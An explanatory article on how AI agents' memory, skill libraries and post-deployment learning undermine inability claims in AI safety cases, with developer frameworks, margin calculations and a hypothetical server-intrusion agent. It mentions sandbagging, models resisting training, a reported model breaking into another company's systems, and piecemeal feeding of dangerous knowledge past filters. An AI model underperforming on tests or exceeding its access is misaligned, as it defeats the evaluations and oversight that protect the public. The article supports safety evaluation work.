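# Capabilities AI agents gain after deployment through memory, skill libraries and learning

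## Inability claims and the kinds of state an agent can keep

An inability claim is a claim that an AI system lacks a dangerous capability even with no safeguards in place. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot break into a well-defended computer network, no matter who uses it or what they ask it to do. Developers support such claims mostly with tests that examine one version of the model at one time, usually shortly before release.

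Many AI systems change after they are tested. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out multi-step tasks. Agents can keep notes between sessions, save code for reuse, load files that users supply and try again after a failure. In some systems the model itself also changes with use. Any of these might enable an agent to do something in its third month that it could not do in the test, and researchers disagree about how far a claim of inability still holds after such changes.

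### The inability argument

Inability claims are part of a safety case, a type of document that comes from safety engineering. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. In such industries, a safety case covers a system from early development to decommissioning, and they criticize AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release.

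*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could write a safety case about AI catastrophes. The developer names the outcomes that must not happen, such as terrorists using the system to make a bioweapon, then argues that their probability during a stated deployment window stays below some threshold, for instance 0.1%. Clymer and colleagues group the possible arguments into four kinds and explain them with reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond. He may be an infant (inability), he may be in jail (control), he may not be inclined to steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security firm may vouch for the diamond's safety (deference). For AI, deference means relying on the judgement of a credible AI adviser.

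Inability is the only one of these arguments that depends on neither restraints nor the system's good behaviour. It has to hold even if the system runs on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) called it the simplest and best understood of the arguments, and said that developers at the time largely relied on it, explicitly or not. But Clymer and colleagues expected that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some of the dangerous capabilities, and that developers could then no longer honestly argue inability.

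The argument has six premises in their version:

1. A red team, meaning a group that plays the attacker, has identified strategies by which users or the AI systems themselves could cause the unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted them.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe tests chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after the developer fine-tunes it to pass them, that is, trains it further for that purpose.
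4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at the proxy tasks.
5. The system will go on failing them throughout the deployment window, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with the users and AI systems whose part it plays.

Evaluators use proxy tasks because nobody can safely test whether a model could build a bioweapon. Clymer and colleagues suggest a set of questions about bioweapon development, with 50% accuracy as the threshold. To test whether an AI system could survive and copy itself across the internet by earning money, they suggest having it set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises in a cyber example, where the test-taker must find a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable system. In the example,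 the claim is that the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, so they need to know how people at both levels score on the same exercises.

The inference works only if an attacker could not skip or replace the proxy task. Clymer and colleagues offer the Mechanical Turk example only as an illustration, and it looks weak because an agent that fails to open that account might earn money some other way.

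Premises 3 and 4 concern elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools or fine-tuning to bring out the most a model can do in a test. Clymer and colleagues consider supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on demonstrations of people doing the task, the best available method. Reinforcement learning gives weaker evidence of inability, because it strengthens successful behaviour when it occurs but does not directly reward searching for that behaviour intelligently. Supervised fine-tuning can also fail. The model may be able to do the task in a way the demonstrations do not show, the training run may go wrong, or the data may be too scarce or too uniform. A sufficiently advanced system might even resist the training. Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, has since become a practical concern. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research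 Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists among its priorities evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

Premise 5 is where memory and learning enter the argument. What it has to cover depends on which parts of an agent can change.

### Weights, scaffold and persistent state

An agent consists of a model's weights, a scaffold and persistent state. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets, and a weights snapshot is the weights as they were when testers examined them. The scaffold is the software around the model. It supplies tools, calls the model repeatedly and selects what goes into the context window, which is the text the model receives each time it runs. Persistent state is whatever the agent carries from one session to the next.

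*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, divides an agent's state more finely. It writes $\mathcal{A}_t$ for the whole agent at step $t$, which has four components: the model's parameters and similar internal state; memory and context; tools and skills; and workflow, the rules that route work between steps or between agents. After a task, one mechanism turns the record of what happened into candidate updates, and another selects one or none of them to produce $\mathcal{A}_{t+1}$. Any of the four components can change in this way. Persistent state is the part of them that use has changed and that outlasts the session, so a developer who tests the model with an empty memory has tested only $\mathcal{A}_0$, the agent before any of these changes.

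Sources differ on whether all of this counts as learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) reserves "continual learning" for changes to the weights and treats memory as looking things up. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes three levels of continual learning: text that builds up within one session, an external store that lasts across sessions, and changes to the parameters. *DelegateEval* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents that perform services for people, likewise treats weights as only one place where an agent can store what it learns. The broader usage suits inability claims better, because a note can change what an agent achieves, just as a training run can.

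The places where state can sit differ in who writes to them and in how easily anyone can check them.

| Where state sits | Who writes it | How it reaches the model | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and memories | The agent, during or after a task; sometimes the user | The scaffold copies all of them, or those that a search picks out, into the context window | Yes, when they are plain text |
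| Skill code | The agent, from procedures that worked | The model picks a skill by its name or description, then runs the code or reads it | Yes, with programming knowledge and time |
| User-supplied files, including skill files | Users, their colleagues, or strangers who publish files for others | The scaffold loads a file when a task calls for it | Yes, but the model's developer may never see it |
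| Adapters (small sets of extra weights) | A training process that the developer or deployer runs on data from use | Software loads the adapter with the model, and it alters the model's computations directly | No, it consists of numbers |
| The weights themselves | The same kind of training process | They are the model | No |

A skill library is a store of the second type. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, has a well-known one. A skill file, by contrast, is a ready-made set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a person or an agent provides.

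An auditor who can read a piece of an agent's state may still find its effect hard to foresee without knowing where it appears. Chen and colleagues give the example of a sentence telling an agent to choose the fastest option for a user even at extra cost. On a web page, the sentence is an untrusted claim. In long-term memory it becomes a preference, and in a workflow rule it can steer many later tasks.

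Some kinds of state are also harder to remove than others. According to the Oxford initiative's post, an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably cut a harmful pattern out of the weights. Chen and colleagues point out that even deleting a bad memory leaves behind any skill or workflow rule that the agent has already derived from it.

### What a later success can show

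An agent may fail a proxy task before release and succeed at a similar one a month later. The first test may have failed to bring out an ability the model already had, the agent may have acquired new information since, or the model itself may have changed. Scores alone are not enough to tell which happened. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before any training.

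In a hypothetical case, a web-hosting company uses an AI agent on its servers. Before release, testers fine-tune a copy of the agent's model on demonstrations and have it try to break into ten practice machines. It has empty notes and gets five attempts at each machine, with half an hour per attempt. It fails every time, and the developer claims that the model cannot break into servers of this type.

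On the agent's third day, an engineer who has locked herself out of a server asks it to get in, and tells it to list every running service and its version number before trying anything else. The agent succeeds with its store still empty and its weights unchanged since release, so it did not learn the ability after deployment. The inability claim was already false when the developer made it. The testers' demonstrations had shown a different route.

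A test can miss an ability because it includes too few tries, as well as because the prompt is poor. A model that solves a task once in twenty tries will fail five tries in a row 77% of the time, and a month of use supplies far more than five. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Some behaviours are common, some appear only over many samples, and some require a series of unlikely steps. A claim that a model cannot do something therefore means little without a stated budget.

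In the second week the agent spends a day failing to recover a backup server from an unfamiliar manufacturer. An engineer then gives it the right sequence of commands, which it saves as a note, and it recovers the next such server in four minutes. Without the note it fails again. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies this situation experimentally, using an agent with frozen weights. The agent works without access to the right answer, and after a failed episode it receives the verified sequence of actions once. The information available to the agent has changed, so the original claim may still be true of the weights snapshot but false of the agent the company now runs.

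A safety case concerns outcomes, so it has to account for an agent's notes even if a note is not itself a capability. A server is no safer if an intruder looks up the commands instead of knowing them already. To describe an agent, it is sensible to draw finer distinctions, as Pacchiardi and colleagues do when they separate factual knowledge, such as a memorised access key, from capabilities and treat tools and permissions as a further category.

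The third week's case fits neither description cleanly. The agent spends six hours writing a script that finds a common misconfiguration, saves the script, and from then on does the same check in seconds. Nobody gave it the answer, although it learned something from the servers' responses. The model could perhaps have written the script before release if the testers had allowed six hours. Because the agent saved the script, it doesn't have to repeat the long search, and an ability that was slow and unreliable becomes routine.

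At the end of the month, the company trains an adapter on sessions that its engineers have approved. Even with its notes and scripts emptied, the agent now breaks into a practice machine of a kind that none of those sessions covered. The release weights fail on the same machine with the same prompt and number of attempts. This time the model itself has changed, so the old test was of a different model.

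Even a change in the weights need not create an ability from nothing. Li and Liu analyse training that rewards good answers while penalising departures from the original model. At the optimum, the odds between two answers $a$ and $b$ become

$$\log\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta},$$

where $p_0$ is an answer's probability before training, $q$ its probability afterwards, $R$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. An answer a thousand times rarer than its rival overtakes it once its advantage in reward exceeds about $6.9\beta$. From outside this could look like a sudden new skill, yet the model could produce the answer before. Donoway and colleagues propose a way to measure how much training has put in. For each training example, they take how badly the model predicted the label when it first met it, subtract the finished model's average error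 on fresh examples, and add up the differences. The total estimates the generalisable information that training wrote into the weights. Their paper develops the measure through proofs and toy models and points to a companion paper for empirical results. The measure covers labelled training data, so it gives no figure for a note or a script.

The company's engineers could partly isolate the cause of a success by testing three combinations: the release weights with an empty store, the release weights with the month's notes, and the new weights with an empty store. If a success needed both the adapter and a note, they still couldn't attribute it to either one alone. They would also have to keep the tasks the same across tests. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), violations rose over time in agents with and without memory because the stream of incoming emails had changed.

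There are three competing views of what premise 5 should require. The snapshot view is that thorough tests of the released version are enough if its measured capability falls well short of the dangerous level. The whole-period view is that the claim must hold for every condition the agent may reach through use during the deployment period. The limited-state view is that developers should restrict what an agent can keep, so that the agent in use stays close to the one they tested.

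## The view that a well-tested snapshot with a margin is enough

People who hold the snapshot view can accept that agents change after release, but they expect the changes to be small compared with what a thorough test already allows for. If a model fails its proxy tasks by a wide margin even after training on worked solutions, the notes it later writes for itself should seldom improve it enough to pass them.

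On this view, a model that still can't do a task after thorough fine-tuning is unlikely to learn it from its own notes. Fine-tuning draws on demonstrations by people who can do the task, while an agent's notes come mostly from its own attempts. An agent that has never succeeded at a task can record only the approaches that failed. Notes also affect the model only through its context window, so it has to follow them using abilities it already has.

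The comparison is less favourable when a task has many steps. An agent that gets slightly further each time can save each step that worked, long before it completes the whole task. The view relies on a margin of safety to cover these gains and any mistakes in the test itself. This margin is the distance between measured capability and the level judged dangerous. It only has to last until the next version, because the developer tests that too.

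Testing a snapshot is also more practical. Its weights are fixed, so two teams can run the same test on it and compare results. After a month of accumulating notes, each customer's agent is different, and nobody can test every version.

### How the cyber template handles later improvement

Goemans and colleagues designed their template for deployment decisions, and much of it accounts for improvement after the test. They begin with the harmful scenarios that need the least sophisticated capabilities. A model that cannot help a beginner find flaws in software probably cannot help with anything worse, so starting there puts some distance between the test and the gravest harms.

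Evaluators then improve the prompts, tools, scaffold and fine-tuning over several rounds on a set of practice tasks. They continue until the agent no longer fails for spurious reasons and further effort brings little improvement, ideally until no known technique would predictably produce a large one. Goemans and colleagues accept less elicitation when the scenario involves unsophisticated attackers. This seems doubtful for agents with persistent state, because a beginner who borrows an agent with accumulated memory and skills benefits from elicitation he could not have done himself.

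To keep up with new techniques, evaluators watch public leaderboards for agents, such as SWE-bench for software engineering and Cybench for hacking, and the sites where developers share their work. If somebody finds a scaffold that greatly improves a similar model, the evaluators learn that their own test may have been too weak. But some builders have reasons to keep their improvements private. Goemans and colleagues respond by setting the capability threshold conservatively, so that a better result in the real world does not immediately amount to a dangerous capability. They respond in the same way to the risk that a state might fine-tune the model on a private database of vulnerabilities that the evaluators have never seen. The template therefore relies heavily on conservative thresholds, but it gives no figure for how conservative they should be.

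The template also includes a protocol for revising the safety case and an emergency protocol for taking the system offline. Both appear in its branch on novel attacks, which resemble no known attack, so evaluators cannot test for them in advance. The developer monitors how people use the system and how threats evolve, and reopens the case if something new turns up. A developer could apply the same protocol when an agent's notes make it better at a familiar attack, but someone would first have to notice the improvement, and a leaderboard would not reveal notes held by a single customer.

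Goemans and colleagues name two ways this could fail. Harm may happen faster than the people monitoring the model can react, and a developer has strong incentives not to shut down a model or withdraw it from the market. An open-weight model cannot be withdrawn, because anyone may have a copy, so Goemans and colleagues expect the case for an open model to require more foresight.

### What prompts developers to test again

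Four large developers have published rules on when they assess a model: Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). None of these documents lists an agent's accumulated notes or skills as a trigger for assessment, though some triggers are broad enough to include them.

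| Developer | What prompts a new assessment | Can state accumulated in use prompt one? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | The first external release, and later versions whose added capability could undermine the earlier justification | Not by itself, although monitoring after release may lead to further analysis |
| Meta | New releases, including those where new tools, scaffolding or workflows materially raise capability; also any change in circumstances that materially alters the earlier assessment | Possibly, as a change in circumstances |
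| Anthropic, current policy | A schedule of three to six months, and models significantly more capable or riskier than those already analysed | The scheduled report can take it into account, but the policy does not name it |
| Anthropic, 2024 policy | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated elicitation gains | In effect yes, because time alone was enough |
| OpenAI | New deployments, and each move from one stage of development to the next | Only if it comes with a significant change in the deployment |

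Google runs its check for capability change after a post-training run, the further training that turns a newly trained model into a product. It compares saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, with the last version it fully assessed. It uses general benchmarks and characteristics such as size, and may add shortened versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. Google does a full assessment only if the new version is meaningfully more capable and the increase could materially undermine the reasons for calling the risk acceptable. In that assessment, it tries to use scaffolding and computing power suited to the systems people will probably build with the model.

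An agent's notes can grow for months without any post-training run, so they would not start this process. Google would be more likely to catch an adapter that it had trained on customers' sessions. The framework lists capability improvements after an assessment among the factors Google may consider when it estimates the risk left over after safeguards. But Google makes that estimate for models that have reached one of its capability levels. It treats a model below all of them as acceptable because the model should lack the necessary capabilities. The framework therefore gives later improvement the least explicit attention when the developer relies on the model being incapable, and the margin has to make up for this.

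Meta comes closest to assessing an agent as a whole. Its examples of changes that may call for a new report include code execution tools, automated research workflows and agent scaffolding. But the rule applies only to what Meta releases, and Meta presumes that a non-material modification leaves the model's risk rating unchanged. An agent might write forty small scripts in a month that are material only in combination, so someone would have to assess them together.

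Meta commits to training a model in a dangerous domain, to estimate the upper limit of its capabilities, if it may release the weights or offer customers a fine-tuning service. For closed products, such training is optional. Much of the support for the snapshot view comes from models that fail even after fine-tuning, and a failure without it is much weaker evidence about what notes could add. Meta also lets test agents use text up to the maximum context length or the point where performance stops rising. Persistent notes are useful partly because they let work continue beyond one context window, so a test within a single window could miss that gain.

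Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, so it reviews a model that has been in use for a year again even if no new version has appeared. Between reports, it publishes an analysis when it deploys a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic counted a model as notably more capable, and so due for a comprehensive assessment, once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. It measured these improvements by elapsed time because it had no better way to estimate them. The rule covered techniques in general, not one agent's memory, but it made the passage of time a sufficient reason for a new test. Under the current policy, the passage of time is a reason for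 a new report, which can draw on older tests.

OpenAI measures capabilities during development and before deployment, combining frequent, inexpensive evaluations with occasional deeper ones. The 2025 framework also covers significant changes to how an existing model is deployed, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI as regarding any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. That concession matters because the snapshot view needs something close to an upper bound.

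OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, from research through internal use to external release. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the next. An agent that keeps learning after external release has no later stage, so OpenAI would have to detect the change through monitoring.

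### How large the margin should be

A margin has to cover what the test missed and what the agent gains before anyone tests it again. With $c$ for measured capability, $T$ for the dangerous level, $e$ for the ability that elicitation failed to bring out and $g$ for the gain until the next test, the claim holds if

$$T - c > e + g.$$

All four quantities have to be on the same scale, which is already difficult. The gain $g$ depends on how fast agents improve and how long the developer waits between tests, so a developer that tests twice as often can use a smaller margin.

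Google uses alert thresholds for this purpose. They are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. If progress makes the safety buffer too small, Google may test more often or adjust the thresholds, but it does not say how large the buffer should be. It may also update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. This may be reasonable when the first threshold was too cautious, but the margin then depends on a judgement the developer makes while waiting to release the model.

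Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic planned tests at every fourfold increase, so the buffer was meant to stop a training run from overshooting a threshold between tests. The policy dealt with better tools and fine-tuning separately, by requiring tests every three months.

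Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common scale for such improvements in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023). They reviewed techniques applied after a model's initial training: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, ways of selecting among several answers, and generating data for further training. For each technique they estimated a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement on the same benchmark without it. Most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase and some more than a twentyfold one, while the fine-tuning they involved typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

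A sixfold buffer would just cover a fivefold gain, and a twentyfold gain would far exceed it. This comparison is rough because Davidson and colleagues worked from published results instead of running experiments, and a technique that helps greatly on one benchmark may do nothing on another. Two fivefold gains also might not combine into a twenty-five-fold gain, because both may correct the same weakness.

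A developer could convert such a factor into a margin in test scores by comparing its own models. Suppose one model solves 30% of a set of practice machines, and another, trained with twenty times the effective compute, solves 45%. A margin of 15 percentage points would then cover roughly a twentyfold gain, if scores rise at a similar rate near the dangerous level. Scores may rise at a different rate there, and the developer may have no model near that level to check.

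A later experiment supports the snapshot view more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Post-Training Enhancements* (2024) that OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 improved its results on a set of autonomy tasks by about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own work on the scaffold added less. If most of the gain comes from training that produces new versions, testing each new version catches most of it. But the set of tasks was small and the models are now old. Neither METR nor Davidson and colleagues studied agents that build up notes over months of use, so their figures give only a rough idea of $g$ for persistent state.

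Meta has published a more concrete threshold for cyberattacks. If a model solves fewer than 75% of simple capture-the-flag challenges in every category, given ten attempts at each, Meta concludes that it poses at most a moderate risk. A model with a 13% chance of solving any given challenge in a single attempt would solve about 75% of them with ten attempts at each and 98% with thirty. The threshold therefore provides little margin against an agent that can keep trying.

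The margin is instead the gap between those puzzles, which have one target and minimal defences, and the attacks that would earn a "high" rating. Meta's example of such an attack is breaking into a realistic corporate network of many machines from start to finish without setting off an alarm. The gap may be very large, but it is hard to tell how much of it a good store of notes would close. The compute-equivalent figures do not help because they concern other tasks.

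The margin also has to cover the best-equipped agent in use, not the average one. Suppose that accumulated state adds an average of 3 percentage points across 10,000 deployments, and that the gains are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 points. The largest gain would then be about 18 points. A developer that tried a few typical deployments and found gains of 3 points could easily choose too small a margin. Real gains may not be normally distributed, and a few customers with unusually rich data could push the maximum higher.

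Some models no longer have this margin. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models' limitations had until then made it confident that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. In August 2026, Free Press Journal reported OpenAI's assessment that its forthcoming model Astra may have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. A developer in that position has to argue that its safeguards, rather than the model's limitations, make deployment safe. The snapshot view still applies to weaker models, and to dangerous capabilities that even the strongest models are far from having.

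### Facts from the deployment and changes between versions

Fine-tuning before release can supply only what the testers know, so it cannot teach a model the layout of a particular company's network, the password in an old configuration file or the odd behaviour of a machine the company built itself. The web-hosting agent gained this kind of knowledge when it saved a sequence of recovery commands. More demonstrations on practice machines would not have helped, because none of them included those commands. Goemans and colleagues worry about a similar case, in which an attacker supplies a private vulnerability database rather than the agent collecting the information while working.

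This weakens the claim that fine-tuning sets an upper limit on later gains. Fine-tuning may well show the limit of what a model can learn to do in general, but an agent that knows where a system's access keys are stored needs less skill to get into it.

A defender of the snapshot view can reply that facts an agent learns about one place mostly help it in that place. Knowing one company's network does not make an agent better at attacking the next company, so it rarely enables harm on the scale these frameworks address. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Local knowledge might enable such harm at a power grid or a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens, but evaluators could test for this by giving the agent the network plan and a working password and seeing whether it still fails.

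The reply works for facts that testers can foresee. It also changes the proxy task, which would have to include whatever a long-serving agent might plausibly know. A developer that sells general access to a model doesn't know most of the places where customers will use it. Some lessons also apply beyond the place where an agent learned them. A note on how a common brand of firewall behaves is useful wherever that firewall is installed, and customers can share notes.

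A separate difficulty is that agents can change between versions. Suppose a developer tests a model in January and releases the next version in July. An agent that starts work in February has five months to collect notes and scripts before the next test, and in July the developer will test the new weights, probably with an empty store. If the customer then connects the old store to the new model, nobody will have tested that combination. Defenders of the snapshot view can answer this objection by starting tests from accumulated state, or by testing on a schedule like Anthropic's instead of only when a new version is released. Both answers are compatible with the snapshot view, but they move it towards the view that the claim must cover the whole deployment period. Laws that require assessment throughout a model's life also move it in that direction.

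Monitoring is the usual answer to the risk that testing and a margin don't cover. OpenAI says it has monitored its frontier models in most internal and external settings since the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which one of its models broke into another company's systems. If a developer claims, based on a test, that its agents can't complete certain attacks and then sees them do so, it has good evidence that the claim is false and can test again or withdraw the model.

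It is less clear how reassuring it is when monitors detect nothing. They look for unsafe behaviour, so they won't reveal that an agent could carry out an attack if nobody has asked it to. A month without detections is better evidence if many people tried to get the agent to carry out an attack and failed than if nobody tried, and a developer can tell which happened only if it also records failed attempts. The developer could also measure capability directly by having staff occasionally run proxy tasks on agents with long histories.

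Monitoring can also blur the line between an inability claim, which has to hold without safeguards, and a control argument, which relies on them. Monitoring that only prompts a new test provides evidence about the inability claim, but monitoring that blocks a dangerous request or shuts an agent down is a safeguard, and an argument that relies on it fails if someone steals the weights. Both kinds require access to the agent. If customers run open weights and store the agent's notes on their own machines, the developer can't observe the agent or read its notes, and the inability claim depends on the margin alone.

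## The view that the claim must cover the whole deployment period

A safety case concerns everything that happens during a deployment window, and people who hold the whole-period view want its inability claim to cover the same period. They read premise 5 of the inability argument literally, as requiring that the system keep failing its proxy tasks while it learns and while people modify it.

Clymer and colleagues illustrate the premise with a model that cannot develop biological weapons when its developer tests it. The developer then trains it online, meaning while it is in use, on hundreds of conversations with biology professors, from which it might infer steps in developing such weapons that it did not know. Nobody in this example is trying to teach the model anything dangerous. Each conversation could be harmless by itself, and a filter that checks them one at a time might pass them all.

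To deal with this, they suggest that developers monitor or forecast capabilities after release and show that a comfortable margin remains. Monitoring requires secure weights, since a developer can't observe or withdraw a stolen copy. For forecasting, they suggest extrapolating from the relationship between training compute and capability. That method suits the next model better than an agent already in use. A few hundred conversations add almost nothing to a model's training compute, yet they might contain what it lacked, and an agent that only writes notes uses no training compute at all. A more useful forecast would predict how capability rises with the amount of work the agent has done.

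Clymer and colleagues would measure the margin with component tasks and easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model can manage only the easiest version of a cyberattack, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that version and a real attack. On the whole-period view, the margin must also cover the capability growth the developer forecasts for the whole deployment period.

### What a period claim has to specify

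Let $\mathcal{A}_0$ be the agent as tested, $C(\mathcal{A})$ the capability of any version of it and $T$ the dangerous level. The snapshot claim is

$$C(\mathcal{A}_0) < T.$$

Now let $\mathcal{R}(N, D)$ be the set of all versions of the agent that permitted use can produce within $N$ tasks and $D$ days. The period claim is

$$C(\mathcal{A}) < T \quad \text{for every } \mathcal{A} \in \mathcal{R}(N, D).$$

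The tested agent belongs to this set, so the period claim implies the snapshot claim, but not vice versa. The period claim has to cover the best-equipped agent in use, not just the average one.

A developer might prefer to state the claim as a probability, as Clymer and colleagues do for catastrophes. Suppose 10,000 agents are in use, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of reaching the dangerous level during the period. The chance that at least one does is about 1%. An agent that can cause a catastrophe may never do so, but 1% is ten times the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable risk. Other parts of the safety case would have to account for the remaining tenfold reduction. The calculation fails if the agents share a store, because they then improve together, or if a malicious user steers an agent towards the dangerous level.

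*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope in which the case holds. For an agent that learns, the scope has to include more than a version number. The right-hand column below gives invented examples for the web-hosting company's agent.

| What the claim specifies | Why it matters | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed state | It determines which versions of the agent the claim covers | Notes and scripts that the agent writes itself, but no adapters and no files from other companies |
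| Volume of use | An agent learns from tasks, and an idle month teaches it little | 150 completed tasks per store, counting every agent that shares the store |
| Expiry date | Attack methods and tools improve even if the agent does not | 90 days after the test |
| Events that void the claim | Some changes make the old evidence irrelevant at once | New weights, a new tool, an imported store, or a success on any practice machine |

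The expiry date is necessary because the dangerous level can change. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) lists, among the reasons for revising a safety case, that the non-AI parts of a harmful plan may become easier. If a laboratory supplier starts selling a component that attackers once had to make, a model that knows less can help them just as much. This lowers $T$, so the agent may become dangerous without learning anything.

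*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) distinguishes between conditions that call for a reassessment and conditions under which the safety case no longer holds. The reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that an AI system could not scheme, meaning covertly pursue its own aims. They want developers to reassess a safety case after model updates, jumps in capability, changes in the scope of deployment or new information about threats. They also want developers to state explicitly the model version, deployment context and capability thresholds beyond which the case no longer holds. For an agent with persistent state, a limit of 150 tasks is easier to apply than a reassessment triggered by a jump in capability, because tasks can simply be counted but somebody has to notice the jump.

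The reviewers add that without a definition of the system, it is unclear what a safety case applies to. Persistent state makes confusion likely, because a developer may use "the model" to mean the weights alone, while the customer runs those weights with four months of saved notes.

### A worked example of an expiry date

The following numbers are invented. An agent's score on a set of proxy tasks, out of 100, depends on how many tasks $n$ it has completed since release:

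$$\text{score}(n) = 20 + 5\log_2\left(1 + \frac{n}{10}\right).$$

The developer judges that a score of 50 would be dangerous. The agent starts at 20, which looks very safe, and reaches 25 after 10 tasks, 30 after 30, 35 after 70, 40 after 150 and 50 after 630. If the developer wants a ten-point margin for errors in its test, the claim expires at 150 tasks.

The margin allows for ability that the tests missed. If the testers failed to bring out five points of ability, so that the agent really started at 25, its true score after 150 tasks is 45 and the claim is still correct when it expires. Without the margin, the developer would have let the claim run to 630 tasks, although this agent would have become dangerous after 310.

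An agent that completes five tasks a day completes 150 in a month. If fifty such agents share one store and learn equally well from each other's notes, they complete 250 tasks a day. The claim then expires on the first day, and the agents become dangerous on the third. The claim could therefore need very different expiry dates for two customers who buy the same product on the same date.

A small error in the growth rate also matters a lot. Suppose each doubling of $1 + n/10$ adds six points instead of five. The agent then reaches 40 after about 91 tasks and 50 after 310. Early tests would hardly reveal the difference, because after 30 tasks the two curves are at 30 and 32, and a 100-item test has a standard error of about 4.6 points at that level. A cautious developer would plan for the steepest curve consistent with its data, set the first expiry early and extend the claim after a new test.

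The formula assumes smooth growth, but a single good note can cause a sudden jump. In its twelfth task, the web-hosting agent might receive a sequence of commands that raises its score by fifteen points to just over 40, which the curve predicts only after about 160 tasks. A limit on the number of tasks cannot rule this out, so the claim must also restrict what may enter the store, or the developer must test again when something unusual enters it.

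### When safety work is no longer the last change

Developers usually train a model, adjust its behaviour for safety, test it and release it. The safety adjustment is the last change to the model, so nothing later undoes it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay about models that update their own weights during use, points out that many current alignment techniques assume frozen weights. If an agent keeps learning after release, its most recent changes come from whatever work its users give it, which no one has chosen with safety in mind.

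Learning after deployment most directly affects inability claims that depend on missing knowledge. A developer can remove dangerous material, such as details about pathogens, from a model's training data. Users may show the released model some of that material, but it can absorb only a limited amount in one session and forgets it afterwards. An agent that retains what it reads can build up the missing knowledge over months. A malicious user could supply it in small pieces, none of which looks alarming. This is harder to detect than an attempt to misuse a developer's fine-tuning service, where the developer can screen the whole dataset before training.

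Tests also become less informative. Before release, evaluators can run a model through thousands of automated scenarios, but its memory store is empty. They could fill the store with synthetic memories of realistic length, but it would be much harder to imitate months of work in which one event leads to another, such as a decision in March that causes a failure in May, which leads the agent to write a new script in June. Evaluators could instead test agents that have done such work at regular intervals, but they would have to pay for each round of tests.

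The developer can recover part of what it loses. If it trains an adapter every night, it can end each run with some safety training and a short test, so that safety work again comes last. If the agent stores only text, a filter can check the notes and an operator can delete them. The argument is therefore strongest for agents whose weights can move arbitrarily far from the tested version.

Repeating the safety training helps less with an inability claim than with a claim that the system behaves well, because such training mostly changes what a model is willing to do. After the training, an agent may refuse to attack a server but still be able to. An inability claim has to hold even when nothing makes the agent refuse, so the developer has to repeat the capability tests to support it.

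### Safety cases revised in operation

If evidence goes out of date, the developer has to replace it while the agent is in use. Clymer and colleagues compare the end of the deployment window to the expiry of a certificate in the nuclear industry, and say the developer must be reassessed to extend the window. Between reassessments, they want third-party auditors to monitor whether the safety case still holds and to revoke certification if new evidence invalidates it. One of their reasons is that AI systems might acquire dangerous knowledge through online learning.

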